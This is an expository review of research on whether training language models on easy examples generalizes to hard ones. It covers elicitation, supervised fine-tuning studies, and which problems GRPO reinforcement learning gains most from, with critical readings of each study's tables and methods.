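The comparison with wrong labels also used linear probes, and only on MMLU. Easy training did better once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Hase and colleagues support this ratio of errors with estimates that experts get about 90% of MMLU questions right but at most 72% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. With clean labels, hard training did better for this method, as the SGR of 69% in the table shows, so errors in the hard labels reversed the result.

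People supervising AI at the edge of their knowledge might make many more mistakes than that. *Guiding Through Complexity* (2024), a study of training on hard mathematics, considers teachers who get 60% to 90% of the hard problems wrong. It also criticizes how Hase and colleagues chose their easy data, arguing that in a fair comparison the easy tasks should be parts of the hard ones. Otherwise, the easy set can contain something useful for the test that the hard set lacks. For example, high-school chemistry questions might cover a topic missing from a set of 160 college questions. This objection matters less when a developer is choosing between two datasets to buy, since useful extra material is then a reason to prefer the easy one.

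### Elicitation as an explanation

Ten school questions help a model with college physics even though they contain none. Hase and colleagues explain this as elicitation, meaning that the model learned the physics in pretraining and the examples only get it to use what it knows. They suggest that examples with correct answers may push the model towards an internal representation of whether a statement is true. If that representation is the same for easy and hard statements, the difficulty of the examples should hardly matter.

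This would also explain why neural networks in older experiments often failed on tests that required combining familiar steps in new ways. Those networks had learned far less before the experiment began, so they had less knowledge for easy examples to bring out.

Some details suggest that the examples were not the main source of the model's knowledge. Llama-2-70b scored higher on MMLU with ten examples in a prompt (57%) than with a linear probe or QLoRA trained on 160 examples (both 53%). QLoRA training also typically consisted of just 12 updates to the weights, which leaves little opportunity to learn a subject.

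A simpler explanation is that the examples show the model the format of the test, such as the fact that it should pick one of four options. To check this, Hase and colleagues had ChatGPT write trivially easy questions in the same format. One asks what people use to wash dishes, with soap, a broom, a shovel and a hammer as the options. They then compared the models' scores on hard questions, without written reasoning:

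| Examples in the prompt | Llama-2-70b, MMLU | Mixtral, MMLU | Llama-2-70b, StrategyQA | Mixtral, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 48.6% | 60.9% | 57.8% |
| Trivial | 52.7% | 53.0% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| Easy | 54.0% | 56.6% | 67.5% | 66.9% |
| Hard | 53.6% | 55.9% | 61.0% | 65.6% |

Easy examples beat trivial ones in all four columns, so format can't fully explain the gains from easy examples. Hase and colleagues also point to Llama-2-70b's result on StrategyQA, where hard examples in the right format added almost nothing.

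Even so, the trivial examples produced between 55% and 75% of the gain from easy examples, depending on the column. Hase put their share at "somewhere around half" in *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), a conversation with Daniel Filan on a podcast about AI safety research.

The trivial examples also cast doubt on the most striking result, the jump from third grade to college. Mixtral scored 53.0% on college questions after trivial examples and 52.8% after third-grade science, while Llama-2-70b scored 52.7% and 51.3%. The trivial examples may not really be better, because these scores come from separate runs, and scores for the same high-school condition differed by up to 1.3 points between runs. But there is no sign that third-grade science helped more than the trivial examples, so any benefit from it probably didn't come from the science.

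How the trivial examples help is less clear, because they combine the right format with correct answers. In his conversation with Filan, Hase treated them as a test of truthfulness, since they prompt the model to answer correctly, whereas the easy examples also indicate the subject. The paper treats them as a test of format alone. Trivial questions with randomly assigned answers would help separate the two effects, since they would keep the format but the answers would no longer be reliably correct.

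### Testing the explanation further

If elicitation is the main mechanism, a model should be able to improve without being given any correct labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation* (2025), Wen, Ankner and colleagues had a pretrained model label examples itself. They searched for mutually consistent labels, each of which the model could predict from the others. Training on these labels worked about as well as training on human labels for spotting common misconceptions, checking GSM8K solutions and judging how helpful a response was.

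The method should also fail when the model has no relevant concept to elicit. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), the full paper on the same project, tests this case with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem is the one that mentions the sun. The model was told only to pick the better poem, and the method failed because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A few labelled examples could have revealed the rule, so labels can do more than elicit existing knowledge. Easy examples would be enough here only because the same rule applies to every poem.

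The amount of training also matters. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that several simple methods without labels compared well with training on about 2,000 correctly labeled examples. With about 30,000 examples, training on correct labels did better, probably because training at that scale teaches the model something new. Hase and colleagues compared easy and hard data using at most 320 training examples. With so few examples, training probably mostly elicits what the model already knows, so their results can't show whether easy data would keep up with hard data in a much larger training run.

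Examples can also bring out the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on very easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied them to harder tasks. On a set of fact-checked political statements, the probes' predictions matched the speaker's political leaning better than they matched the facts, even though the prompt asked about the facts. Probes that had found a general representation of truth should have picked out the true claims.

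With Llama 3.1 70B, the same kind of probe did well at telling safe computer commands from malicious ones. Given one sequence of each kind, it would rank them correctly 87% of the time. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it would do so 67% of the time, although another method reached 75% with that model. These results don't contradict the original ones, because Canavan and colleagues' easy training data differed from the test data much more than high-school science differs from college science. But they suggest that the representation of truth is less universal than the explanation requires.

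Hase told Filan that he found the results promising for tasks that people have good reason to think a model can already do, where they only need to steer it. He compared the case of truly new tasks, for which nothing in pretraining prepared the model, to the older experiments in which neural networks often failed. College exam questions clearly belong to the first group.

### Were the answers in the pretraining data?

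Hase and colleagues could not check whether their test questions were in the pretraining data of Llama-2-70b or Mixtral. All four benchmarks were public, and a model that has memorized the answer to a hard question can get it right without generalizing.

Memorised answers would tend to push the SGR towards 100%, because easy and hard examples could prompt recall equally well. This may have happened with Qwen-72B. On hard StrategyQA questions, it scored 55.7% with no examples, 85.1% with easy ones and 84.9% with hard ones, while Llama-2-70b and Mixtral gained only about four to six points from either kind. Hase and colleagues suspect that Qwen had trained on StrategyQA questions with written reasoning. Its SGR of 101% is therefore probably very weak evidence of generalization.

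Llama-2-70b shows no such obvious jump, and its modest 54% on college questions suggests that it hadn't memorised most of the answers. Partial memorisation is harder to rule out. Hase and colleagues recommend repeating the test on private questions, or on questions written after a model's pretraining data was collected.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on newer models with the same difficulty measures and the SGR. This would be hard to do with the same benchmarks, because a current model that answers more than 90% of the questions before training can gain only a few points, and the SGR is unstable when the possible gain is that small. A useful repetition would need harder questions, preferably unpublished, and enough of them to measure small gains.

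Related experiments on later models had mixed results. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small instances of problems such as planning, where the graph describing each problem had at most 14 nodes and connections in total. Performance on larger instances improved with every training method except plain supervised fine-tuning. This supports easy-to-hard generalization in a broad sense, but no model was trained on the large instances for comparison, so the results don't show how close training on small instances comes to training on large ones.

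Kordi and colleagues came closest to retesting the original claim. They used seven models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families and found much weaker transfer from easy examples to hard ones, but they changed the difficulty measure and the training method as well as the models.

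## What supervised experiments count against that result?

In some experiments with prompting and supervised fine-tuning, hard examples produced better models than easy ones. In others, training helped most on problems about as difficult as the training examples, which would limit easy-to-hard generalization. But few of these experiments compared easy and hard training data on the same hard test, as Hase and colleagues did, so they contradict that result less directly than their conclusions suggest.

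### Fine-tuning on the hardest third

Swayamdipta and colleagues also tested how useful their "hard-to-learn" examples, which often had wrong labels, are for training. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 2019 model that chose between listed answers instead of writing its own. One of their datasets, WinoGrande, has about 40,000 training sentences, each with a gap that the model must fill with one of two options.

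They ranked the examples by an earlier model's confidence in the listed answers, from highest (easiest) to lowest (hardest), then trained new models on different thirds of the data. The "ambiguous" third contained the examples with the highest variability. They tested each model on WinoGrande questions and on the Winograd Schema Challenge, an older set of similar questions.

| Training data | WinoGrande | Winograd Schema Challenge |
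|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Random third | 73.3% | 85.6% |
| Easiest third | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Hardest third | 77.9% | 87.2% |
| Most ambiguous third | 78.7% | 87.6% |

Training on the easiest third of the examples gave worse results on both tests than training on a random third, and training on the hardest third gave better results. On three other language datasets, the hardest third beat a random third by 0.7 to 5 percentage points when the test questions came from a different source than the training data.

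However, the WinoGrande test favours hard training data. The dataset's creators had removed test questions that simple classifiers could answer, whereas Swayamdipta and colleagues chose their training examples from an unfiltered set. The hardest third of the training examples therefore probably resembled the test more closely than the easiest third.

The gap also contradicts that result less than it seems to. Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, which can serve as the zero-shot baseline. Training on the easiest third of examples gained 19.4 points above that baseline on WinoGrande, and training on the hardest third gained 27.9, so easy training recovered 70% of the gain from hard training. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, it recovered 91%. Both figures fall within the range that Hase and colleagues describe as a success for easy data.

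Easy examples were also necessary when the training set was small. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, it did no better than guessing. When they replaced a tenth of those examples with easy ones, the model learned the task and did better on WinoGrande than one trained on a random sample of the same size. Replacing too many lowered its performance.

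### Prompts with more reasoning steps

Hard examples also did well in prompts. Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, put eight worked examples before each test problem and compared ways of choosing them. They used two OpenAI models of the time, GPT-3 and Codex. These are the results on the GSM8K word problems:

| Examples in the prompt | Average steps per example | GPT-3 | Codex |
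|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten for earlier research | 3.4 | 48.1% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 2.8 | 49.7% | 60.4% |
| Those with the most steps | 9.0 | 55.4% | 66.6% |

Both models scored about six points higher with the hard examples than with random ones. But on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, Codex scored lower with hard examples (95.8%) than with random ones (97.3%).

A prompt with nine-step examples is longer and contains more reasoning in total, so Fu and colleagues checked whether that explained the gain. They compared eight examples of nine steps with 24 examples of three steps, which makes 72 steps either way. Accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems was 58.5% with the eight hard examples and 51% with the 24 easier ones. But with the eight longest examples by number of characters, it was 57%, only three problems fewer than with the hardest examples. On MathQA, another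 set of maths problems, accuracy was 42.5% with the hardest examples and 31% with the longest, which is better evidence that the number of steps matters.

This conflicts with Hase and colleagues, who found that easy and hard prompts did equally well across GSM8K problems of all difficulties. The choice of model may be part of the reason. Fu and colleagues found that Flan-T5, with 11 billion parameters, scored 21% on GSM8K with either random or hard examples. But Hase and colleagues got equal results with Llama-2-70b, which is much larger, so model size alone doesn't clearly explain them.

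It is also unclear which test problems benefited from hard prompts. Fu and colleagues write in their text that hard prompts did about as well as simple ones on hard problems and better on easier problems. But according to the caption for the same GSM8K results, simple prompts did better on problems of up to three steps and hard prompts did better on longer ones. The caption's version would agree with Hase and colleagues' results by difficulty, while the text's version would be a case of hard-to-easy generalization.

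The examples may have changed how thoroughly the models solved problems more than they changed the models' knowledge. Codex wrote solutions with more steps when given hard prompts. A current reasoning model already writes long solutions, so a long example would probably help it less.

### Solving the hard problem but failing the easy one

Training on hard problems may not be enough, because a model that can solve a hard problem sometimes fails an easier version of it. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found this in *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems*. They built 732 pairs of problems in mathematics, programming and following instructions. GPT-4 drafted a harder version of each easy problem, and human annotators chose and corrected the drafts. In one pair, the easy problem is to count the bedrooms in two houses with three bedrooms each, and the hard one is to count the windows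 if each bedroom has two.

Their consistency score is the chance that a model solves the easy problem in a pair, given that it has solved the hard one:

consistency = sum of (chance on easy × chance on hard) / sum of (chance on hard)

Suppose a model is tested on two pairs of problems, each with an easy problem and a hard one. In the first pair, it solves the easy problem 90% of the time and the hard one 80% of the time. In the second, it solves the easy problem 50% of the time and the hard one 20% of the time. Its consistency is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2), or 82%. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest average consistency across the three subjects, at 92.2%. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 scored 79.8%, and the weakest model scored 51%.

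Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 2,500 GSM8K problems, varying the mix of easy and hard problems and repeating each run three times. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, but a mix of 80% hard and 20% easy did better than hard problems alone. Hard examples also gave higher consistency than easy ones in prompts containing one to four examples.

These results are weak evidence about accuracy on hard problems, because consistency can fall when a model gets better at them. If training raised the 20% in the example to 60% and changed nothing else, the model would solve more hard problems, but its consistency would drop from 82% to 73% because the extra successes would come from the pair where it often fails the easy problem. So the fine-tuning experiment suggests that hard data makes a model more dependable on easier versions of problems it can solve, but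 it does not suggest that easy data is worse for learning to solve hard problems.

### Selecting a thousand problems

s1-32B, a reasoning model from 2025, was fine-tuned on 1,000 problems with written reasoning, selected from a pool of 59,000 for a combination of difficulty, variety and quality. Training on the whole pool brought no substantial improvement.

Difficulty alone doesn't explain that success. The developers also tried three alternative sets of 1,000 problems each: those with the longest written reasoning (a rough measure of difficulty), a set chosen only for variety, and a set chosen at random. Training on these sets instead lowered the score on the 2024 AIME by about 30% on average. The exam has only thirty questions, so differences between the three are hard to judge. None of the sets consisted of easy problems, so the experiment supports careful selection but doesn't compare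 easy data with hard.

### Transfer between similar difficulties

Comparing only an easy set with a hard set can miss the effect of training on problems of intermediate difficulty. In *Easy2Hard-Bench*, Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) split training problems into seven groups by difficulty and fine-tuned a model on each. They also trained one model on a random mix of the same size, then tested all eight models across the whole range of difficulty.

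The experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo for GSM8K and for a collection of school mathematics contest problems, including some from the AMC and AIME. For chess puzzles, they used a version of GPT-2, a much smaller and older model, trained on records of real games. The difficulty estimates came from students' results for the contest problems, players' ratings for the chess puzzles, and thousands of language models' answers for GSM8K.

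In all three cases, training tended to help most on test problems of similar difficulty. Ding and colleagues call this pattern a "generalization ridge" because the best results lie along the diagonal in a plot of training difficulty against test difficulty. On GSM8K, the benefit shrank as the training problems got harder. On both mathematics sets, training on hard problems transferred much less well than training on the random mix. The chess model's gains extended to a wider range of difficulties around the training level.

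This is evidence against fully replacing a mix with either easy or hard data. But Ding and colleagues subtracted the score of the model trained on the random mix, not the zero-shot baseline. A negative result therefore means that training on a group worked less well than training on the mix, though it could still have worked much better than no training.

It is unclear whether chess transferred more widely because of the amount of data, the model or the game itself. Each chess group had roughly 10,000 puzzles, compared with about 425 problems in each contest group, and the chess model was a specialist. Ding and colleagues also smoothed the results to draw a continuous map, which can make a ridge look more regular than the results of the seven training runs behind it.

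### Training on one tenth at a time

Kordi and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind. For each of six benchmarks (ARC, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, MATH and MuSR), they fine-tuned fresh copies of seven models on each of the ten IRT difficulty groups, a total of 420 training runs.

The models were Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. All seven were instruction-tuned, meaning already trained to follow requests and answer questions. Kordi and colleagues trained each copy for five epochs (passes through its group), then measured how much its accuracy on the other nine groups had changed from the zero-shot baseline.

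The results appear as heat maps, which are grids of coloured cells. Each row is a training group and each column a test group, both ordered from easiest to hardest. A blue cell means that fine-tuning raised the score, and a red cell means that it lowered the score. The diagonal is blank because the training and test questions there would be the same. Cells to the right of the diagonal show easy-to-hard generalization, and cells to the left show hard-to-easy.

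A small grid with invented numbers, in percentage points, shows how to read one:

| Trained on | Easy test | Medium test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | – | +5 | +2 |
| Medium | +3 | – | +2 |
| Hard | −4 | +5 | – |

To compare training sets, the reader has to look down a column, where the test stays the same. On the hard test, easy and medium training both gain only two points, so easy training is just as good there. The drop from +5 to +2 across the top row is therefore not evidence of weak easy-to-hard generalization. The gains shrink because hard questions are harder to improve on. Hard training, in the bottom row, has a different problem because it lowers the score on the easy test.

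Kordi and colleagues mostly describe how the gains fall along the rows, which shows how far the benefit of training on one group extends. A comparison with Hase and colleagues requires the columns, which show how different training groups affect the same test group. Calculating the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR) for the hardest group also requires the gain from training on that group, but the diagonal is blank. The closest available substitute is the gain from training on the second-hardest group.

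### What the heat maps show

The results differ a good deal between benchmarks. These are the main patterns that Kordi and colleagues describe:

| Benchmark | Questions per group | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | about 1,200 | Training on the easiest group helped on nearby groups, but performance fell off quickly in the harder half |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 525 | Training on the hardest groups lowered scores on easier ones |
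| GSM8K | about 132 | Qwen2.5 models improved moderately across difficulties, while Llama models gained nothing from most groups |
| ARC | 117 | Scores hardly changed, whatever the training group |

Across the benchmarks, Kordi and colleagues found the largest gains when the training and test questions were similarly difficult. As the gap in difficulty widened, the gains shrank and eventually turned into losses, whether models were trained on easy questions and tested on hard ones or the reverse. Larger models scored higher overall, but their gains from fine-tuning were just as limited.

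The decline with distance matches the ridge that Ding and colleagues found using other models. It also partly matches the results of Hase and colleagues, whose models gained less on college questions from third-grade examples than from high-school ones. But Kordi and colleagues go further and say their MMLU-Pro result directly challenges the claim that easy data is enough for hard tasks.

They also say the patterns are consistent across models and benchmarks, which is too strong. On GSM8K, the result depended on the model family. On ARC, the gains were too small to decline much with distance.

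### Small groups and single runs

Some heat map cells are based on very few questions. MuSR has only about 76 questions per group and GSM8K has about 132, so a single GSM8K question changes a score by about 0.8 percentage points.

If fine-tuning changed the result on 20 of those 132 questions, and each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change would have a standard deviation of √20, or about 4.5 questions (3.4 percentage points). Many cells would look clearly red or blue even though the model had not become better or worse. If the same share of answers changed in an MMLU-Pro group, the standard deviation would be only about 1.1 points. The MMLU-Pro heat map is therefore much stronger evidence than the MuSR or GSM8K ones.

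Kordi and colleagues also ran each training run only once, all with the same random seed. An unlucky run can lower every cell in its row, which can look like a pattern. The results agree across seven models, so bad luck is less likely to explain the overall decline, but it is a reason to distrust individual rows.

Small groups also limit how much the models can learn. Training on a MuSR group updated the model's weights only about 50 times, compared with about 750 times for an MMLU-Pro group. Kordi and colleagues tried two other benchmarks whose groups, with fewer than 55 training questions each, were not much smaller than MuSR's. They found no meaningful sign that the models had learned those tasks and left the results out of their main analysis.

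### Models that had little left to gain

Instruction tuning had probably already taught these models much of what easy examples teach. Hase and colleagues' main model was not instruction-tuned, and trivial questions alone produced more than half of its gain from easy examples. An instruction-tuned model already responds to a question by picking one of the options, so much of that gain is no longer available.

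Scores on the left side of a heat map, where the questions are easiest, also have little room to improve. If a model already answers 97% of these questions correctly, training can raise its accuracy by at most three points but can lower it by far more. Small gains there can't show that training on hard examples transfers poorly, although losses still need an explanation.

On multiple-choice benchmarks, some questions probably end up in the hardest group because most models choose the same tempting wrong answer. One possible explanation is that a model trained only on such questions learns to avoid the obvious option. It would then improve on other hard questions and get worse on easy ones, without having learned anything about the subject.

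Difficulty can also be mixed up with the type of task, especially on BIG-Bench Hard, which combines many tasks. The answer to one question in its easiest tenth, the value of "( not True ) and True and False", is "False", while the answer to one in the hardest tenth is the letter B. If groups close in difficulty share more tasks than groups far apart, training will transfer best between neighbouring groups even if difficulty itself has no effect. Repeating the experiment within a single task would separate the effect of difficulty from that of task type.

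### What the models learned to write

Fine-tuning results depend on the form of the training answers as well as the difficulty of the questions. In the examples that Kordi and colleagues print, the answers for ARC and MMLU-Pro are single letters with no reasoning, while those for GSM8K contain short worked solutions. An instruction-tuned model that normally reasons before answering may stop doing so after training on single letters, and its score could then fall regardless of how difficult the training questions were.

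Kordi and colleagues saw a similar drop on MATH, where fine-tuning on the benchmark's own final answers or worked solutions substantially lowered every model's score. To avoid this, they sampled many solutions from Qwen2.5 14B and Llama 3.1 8B and trained on the correct ones, so that each model family learned from text in its own style. The drop shows that the form of the answers can outweigh any benefit from their content. They don't describe replacing the answers in the other benchmarks.

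The replacement may also have been uneven. If neither model solved a problem, the original solution presumably stayed in the training data. This would happen most often in the hardest groups, so they would contain more of the text that had lowered scores.

Some of the gains that Qwen2.5 models made from GSM8K groups of every difficulty may also have come from a change in style. Kordi and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, so a model that writes long solutions could run out of space before reaching its answer. Fine-tuning on GSM8K's short solutions could then raise its score by teaching it to be brief.

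A score below the zero-shot baseline is therefore weak evidence that the difficulty gap caused the drop. Suppose training on bare letters lowers a model's score by five points and the content of easy examples raises it by three. The heat map will show a two-point loss, even though the easy examples taught the model something useful. Comparing against Ding and colleagues' random mix avoids this problem because a model trained on the mix learns from answers in the same form. Kordi and colleagues could have made the same check by adding a row for a random tenth of each benchmark.

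A fixed drop in scores from fine-tuning can't explain why the gains shrink with distance, since it would lower every score about equally. That part of the result is harder to dismiss, particularly on MMLU-Pro, where the groups are large. But MMLU-Pro's subjects range from law to engineering, and if some are more common in the harder groups, the change of subject could cause part of the decline.

### When no training helps

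Kordi and colleagues' ARC results are the closest match to Hase and colleagues' experiments, and they don't contradict them. Hase and colleagues found that easy and hard training examples worked about equally well for hard ARC questions. Kordi and colleagues found that training on any difficulty group changed the scores very little, so easy and hard training also did about equally well there.

Hase and colleagues' model gained from both easy and hard examples, whereas Kordi and colleagues' models gained from neither. The SGR can't be used to compare them, because it divides by the gain from hard training, which was zero for Kordi and colleagues' models. Kordi and colleagues count ARC as a benchmark with almost no generalization across difficulty, but if no training set improved the scores, there was no gain to transfer.

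## Which problems does reinforcement learning gain most from?

Reinforcement learning gains most from problems that a model usually fails but sometimes solves. In most of the experiments, models improved less from training on problems they already solved nearly every time, and hardly at all from training on problems they almost never solved. Both results follow from how GRPO uses right and wrong answers.

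### How GRPO learns from a problem

For each problem, GRPO samples a group of solutions, often eight, from the current model. An automatic check marks each solution 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then subtracts the group's average mark from each solution's mark to get that solution's "advantage". It adjusts the model's weights to make solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting version.

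If two of the eight solutions are correct, the average mark is 0.25, so each correct solution has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, each mark equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the problem from that group.

If the model's pass rate on a problem is *p*, the chance that a group of eight contains both right and wrong solutions is 1 − *p*⁸ − (1 − *p*)⁸:

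| Pass rate | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 90% | 57% |
| 99% | 8% |

The formula is symmetrical, so it gives the same value for a problem with a 10% pass rate as for one with a 90% pass rate. But training tends to raise the pass rate, so the easier problem soon approaches 100% and stops producing mixed groups. The model can keep learning from the harder problem for longer, because its pass rate has to go through 50%, where almost every group is mixed.

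This advantage disappears if the problem is too hard. At a pass rate of 0.1%, only about one group in 125 would contain a correct solution.

Many versions of GRPO also divide each advantage by the standard deviation of the marks in the group, which makes rare successes count for more. When four of eight solutions are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 1, but when only one is correct, its advantage is about 2.6. This helps if the rare success came from good reasoning, but it also strongly reinforces a lucky guess.

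### Training on the hardest tenth

Pikus and colleagues compared four ways of choosing a tenth of the training problems in a dataset. They used two datasets: GSM8K, which has 7,473 training problems, and Tracking Shuffled Objects, the swapping task from BIG-Bench Hard. To measure difficulty, they sampled five attempts at each GSM8K problem and ten at each swap problem. They trained separate copies of each model on the tenth with the lowest pass rates, the tenth with the highest, a tenth from around the middle, and a random tenth. Every copy trained for 1,000 steps, with one problem and eight solutions per step.

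The table shows how many percentage points each model gained on held-out problems:

| Task | Model | Easiest | Middle | Hardest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 3.5 | 26.7 | 34.2 | 29.5 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-14B | 8.3 | 24.3 | 39.4 | 34.9 |
| GSM8K | Phi-4 | 14.9 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 36.2 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3-4B | 0.8 | −3.2 | 13.6 | −1.6 |
| Shuffled objects | Qwen3-14B | 3.2 | 10.1 | 22.4 | 12.5 |
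| Shuffled objects | Phi-4 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 32.8 | 28.8 |

Training on the hardest tenth of problems gave the largest gain in all six cases. On GSM8K, the easiest tenth did far worse than any other choice, but a random tenth produced 86% to 97% of the gain from the hardest tenth. On this task, avoiding a set of only easy problems therefore mattered much more than finding the hardest ones.

The evidence from shuffled objects is weaker because the task has only 250 problems. Half were used for testing, so training on a tenth of the rest meant repeating about 12 problems about 80 times each. Qwen3-4B's gain of 13.6 points amounts to 17 more correct answers on the test.

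Some of the headline figures are also higher than the detailed results. The paper's abstract reports gains of "up to 47%" from hard examples, but the largest gain in its tables is about 40 points. In a blog post about the study, Ye, one of its three authors, reports gains of 34 to 47 points across both tasks, but the table for shuffled objects shows gains of 14 to 33 points.

### How many steps the model could learn from

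Pikus and colleagues explain the gap between easy and hard problems with the share of training steps that had a mixed group, which they call the "learnable percentage". When Qwen3-4B trained on the easiest tenth of GSM8K, only 3.7% of the 1,000 steps had a mixed group, compared with 34.1% on the hardest tenth. The pattern was similar for Qwen3-14B (7.8% and 29.5%) and Phi-4 (6.6% and 40.2%).

According to Ye, this percentage accounts for about two thirds of the variation in gains across all the models and selection methods. But on GSM8K, all three models gained less from the middle tenth than from the random tenth, even though they had slightly more mixed groups with the middle tenth. A random tenth contains some hard problems and a wider range of difficulty, and either could have helped.

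Pikus and colleagues then repeated the GSM8K experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, which they describe as much weaker at the start. They expected the choice of problems to matter less, because fewer of them would be too easy. This is what they found:

| Training problems | Gain (points) | Steps with a mixed group |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 36.5 | 20.9% |
| Middle | 39.4 | 42.0% |
| Hardest | 40.3 | 55.2% |
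| Random | 39.4 | 39.3% |

Training on the easiest tenth of problems produced 91% of the gain from the hardest tenth for Llama, but only 10% for Qwen3-4B. "Easy" was relative in both cases, but Llama still made mistakes on its easiest problems, and about 209 mixed groups, which contain both right and wrong answers, apparently provided most of the benefit. Easy problems therefore give poor results mainly when the model has already mastered them.

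In a second experiment, Pikus and colleagues split 1,000 GSM8K problems into those with a pass rate below 25% and the rest. The harder group contained 343 to 409 problems, depending on the model. Training on it gave scores 12 to 14 points higher than training on the easier group. Averaged over GSM8K and shuffled objects, training on the harder group also did slightly better than training on all the problems (85% versus 82%). This is good evidence that adding problems a model can already solve is a poor use of training steps.

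The method is less clearly a way to save money on annotation, which is how the paper presents it. Measuring a pass rate requires the correct answer, so a developer would have to pay for answers to every problem before choosing the hardest tenth. The method would still save computing time during training. To save on labels, the developer would need a way to estimate difficulty without them, such as measuring how often the model's attempts disagree. The study doesn't test one.

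### Were the models learning mathematics?

Part of the large gain on GSM8K may have come from learning how to present an answer. Pikus and colleagues don't give the models' starting scores, but Qwen3-14B gained 39.4 points, so it can't have started above 60.6%. That is surprisingly low for a model of its size on grade-school problems. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, measured 61.4% on the same benchmark for Qwen2.5-1.5B, an older model about a ninth of the size.

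The two studies used different prompts and settings, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, Qwen3-14B probably failed many problems for reasons other than mathematics. The automatic check extracts a final number from the solution, so a model that runs out of space before finishing, or gives its answer in an unexpected form, gets no credit for correct reasoning.

Such failures would also affect which problems look hard. If a model tends to run out of space on problems with long solutions, those problems will have low pass rates and end up in the hardest tenth. Training on them would then give the model the most practice at finishing within the space allowed. Counting the answers marked wrong because they were missing or unreadable, before and after training, would show how much of the gain came from fixing these failures. Without that count, the gain of 34 to 39 points is best read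 as the combined effect of better reasoning and better presentation.

Pikus and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on much harder problems, the fifteen in the first paper of the 2025 AIME, and counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was correct. The model solved five before training, five after training on either the easiest tenth of GSM8K or a random tenth, four after the middle tenth, and six after the hardest tenth. The one-problem gain from the hardest tenth could easily be chance, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that only hard examples give meaningful gains on harder problems.

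### Hard questions about charts

Training on hard examples also worked better in an experiment on answering questions about charts. In *Chart-RL*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that can process images. The easy training set had 6,200 questions that required reading off one value, such as the sodium content of a particular sample. The hard set had 448 questions that took several steps, such as finding the accuracy of the model with the second-highest running time, which requires ranking the models by time first.

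| Training | MultiChartQA | ChartInsights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 36.4% |
| 6,200 easy questions | 34.8% | 36.0% |
| 10 hard questions | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| 100 hard questions | 39.2% | 39.7% |
| 448 hard questions | 41.1% | 40.6% |

The easy questions gave no improvement on either benchmark, while ten hard ones produced about two thirds of the gain from all 448. A model can't learn much about charts in general from ten questions, so most of this gain probably came from eliciting abilities the model already had. Learning the answer format is a less likely explanation, because the model could have learned that from the easy questions too.

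The model already answered about 20% of the hard questions correctly at the start of training, and it kept improving on them throughout. Its accuracy on the easy questions quickly rose to about 90% and then levelled off. The pattern was the same on GSM8K, where easy problems soon stopped producing mixed groups.

However, the easy questions came from PlotQA and the hard ones from CharXiv, so they differed in more than difficulty. PlotQA's questions follow templates, and the model may have gained from CharXiv's more varied charts and wording as well as its harder reasoning. Comparing easy and hard questions about the same CharXiv charts would separate these effects.

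The training method also mattered. When Zhang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train the model on the answers to the hard questions, it scored 32.9% on MultiChartQA and 34.7% on ChartInsights, both lower than with no training. Fine-tuning on reasoning written by GPT-4o raised the scores to 39.1% and 40.3%, close to reinforcement learning's results. So the same hard material can lower or raise a model's scores, depending on whether training encourages it to reason before answering.

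Another way to benefit from difficulty is to make existing questions harder. Dai et al., in *Harder Is Better*, rewrote mathematics questions to make them harder but kept the original answers, so nobody had to solve the new versions to label them. They also changed GRPO to give harder questions more weight. Together, these changes outperformed existing methods on a range of mathematical reasoning tasks.

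### When problems become too hard

The hard problems in these experiments were ones the models could still learn to solve. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) covers problems closer to the point where a model has no success at all. The researchers gave each model eight attempts at every MATH training problem. They counted a problem as easy if all eight attempts were correct, hard if none was, and medium otherwise. They then trained on each group with GRPO and averaged the scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

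| Training problems | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9% | 36.1% | 21.3% |
| Easy | 33.6% | 43.0% | 20.8% |
| Medium | 38.1% | 47.6% | 21.3% |
| Hard | 31.9% | 35.5% | 19.7% |
| All | 37.6% | 46.7% | 20.8% |

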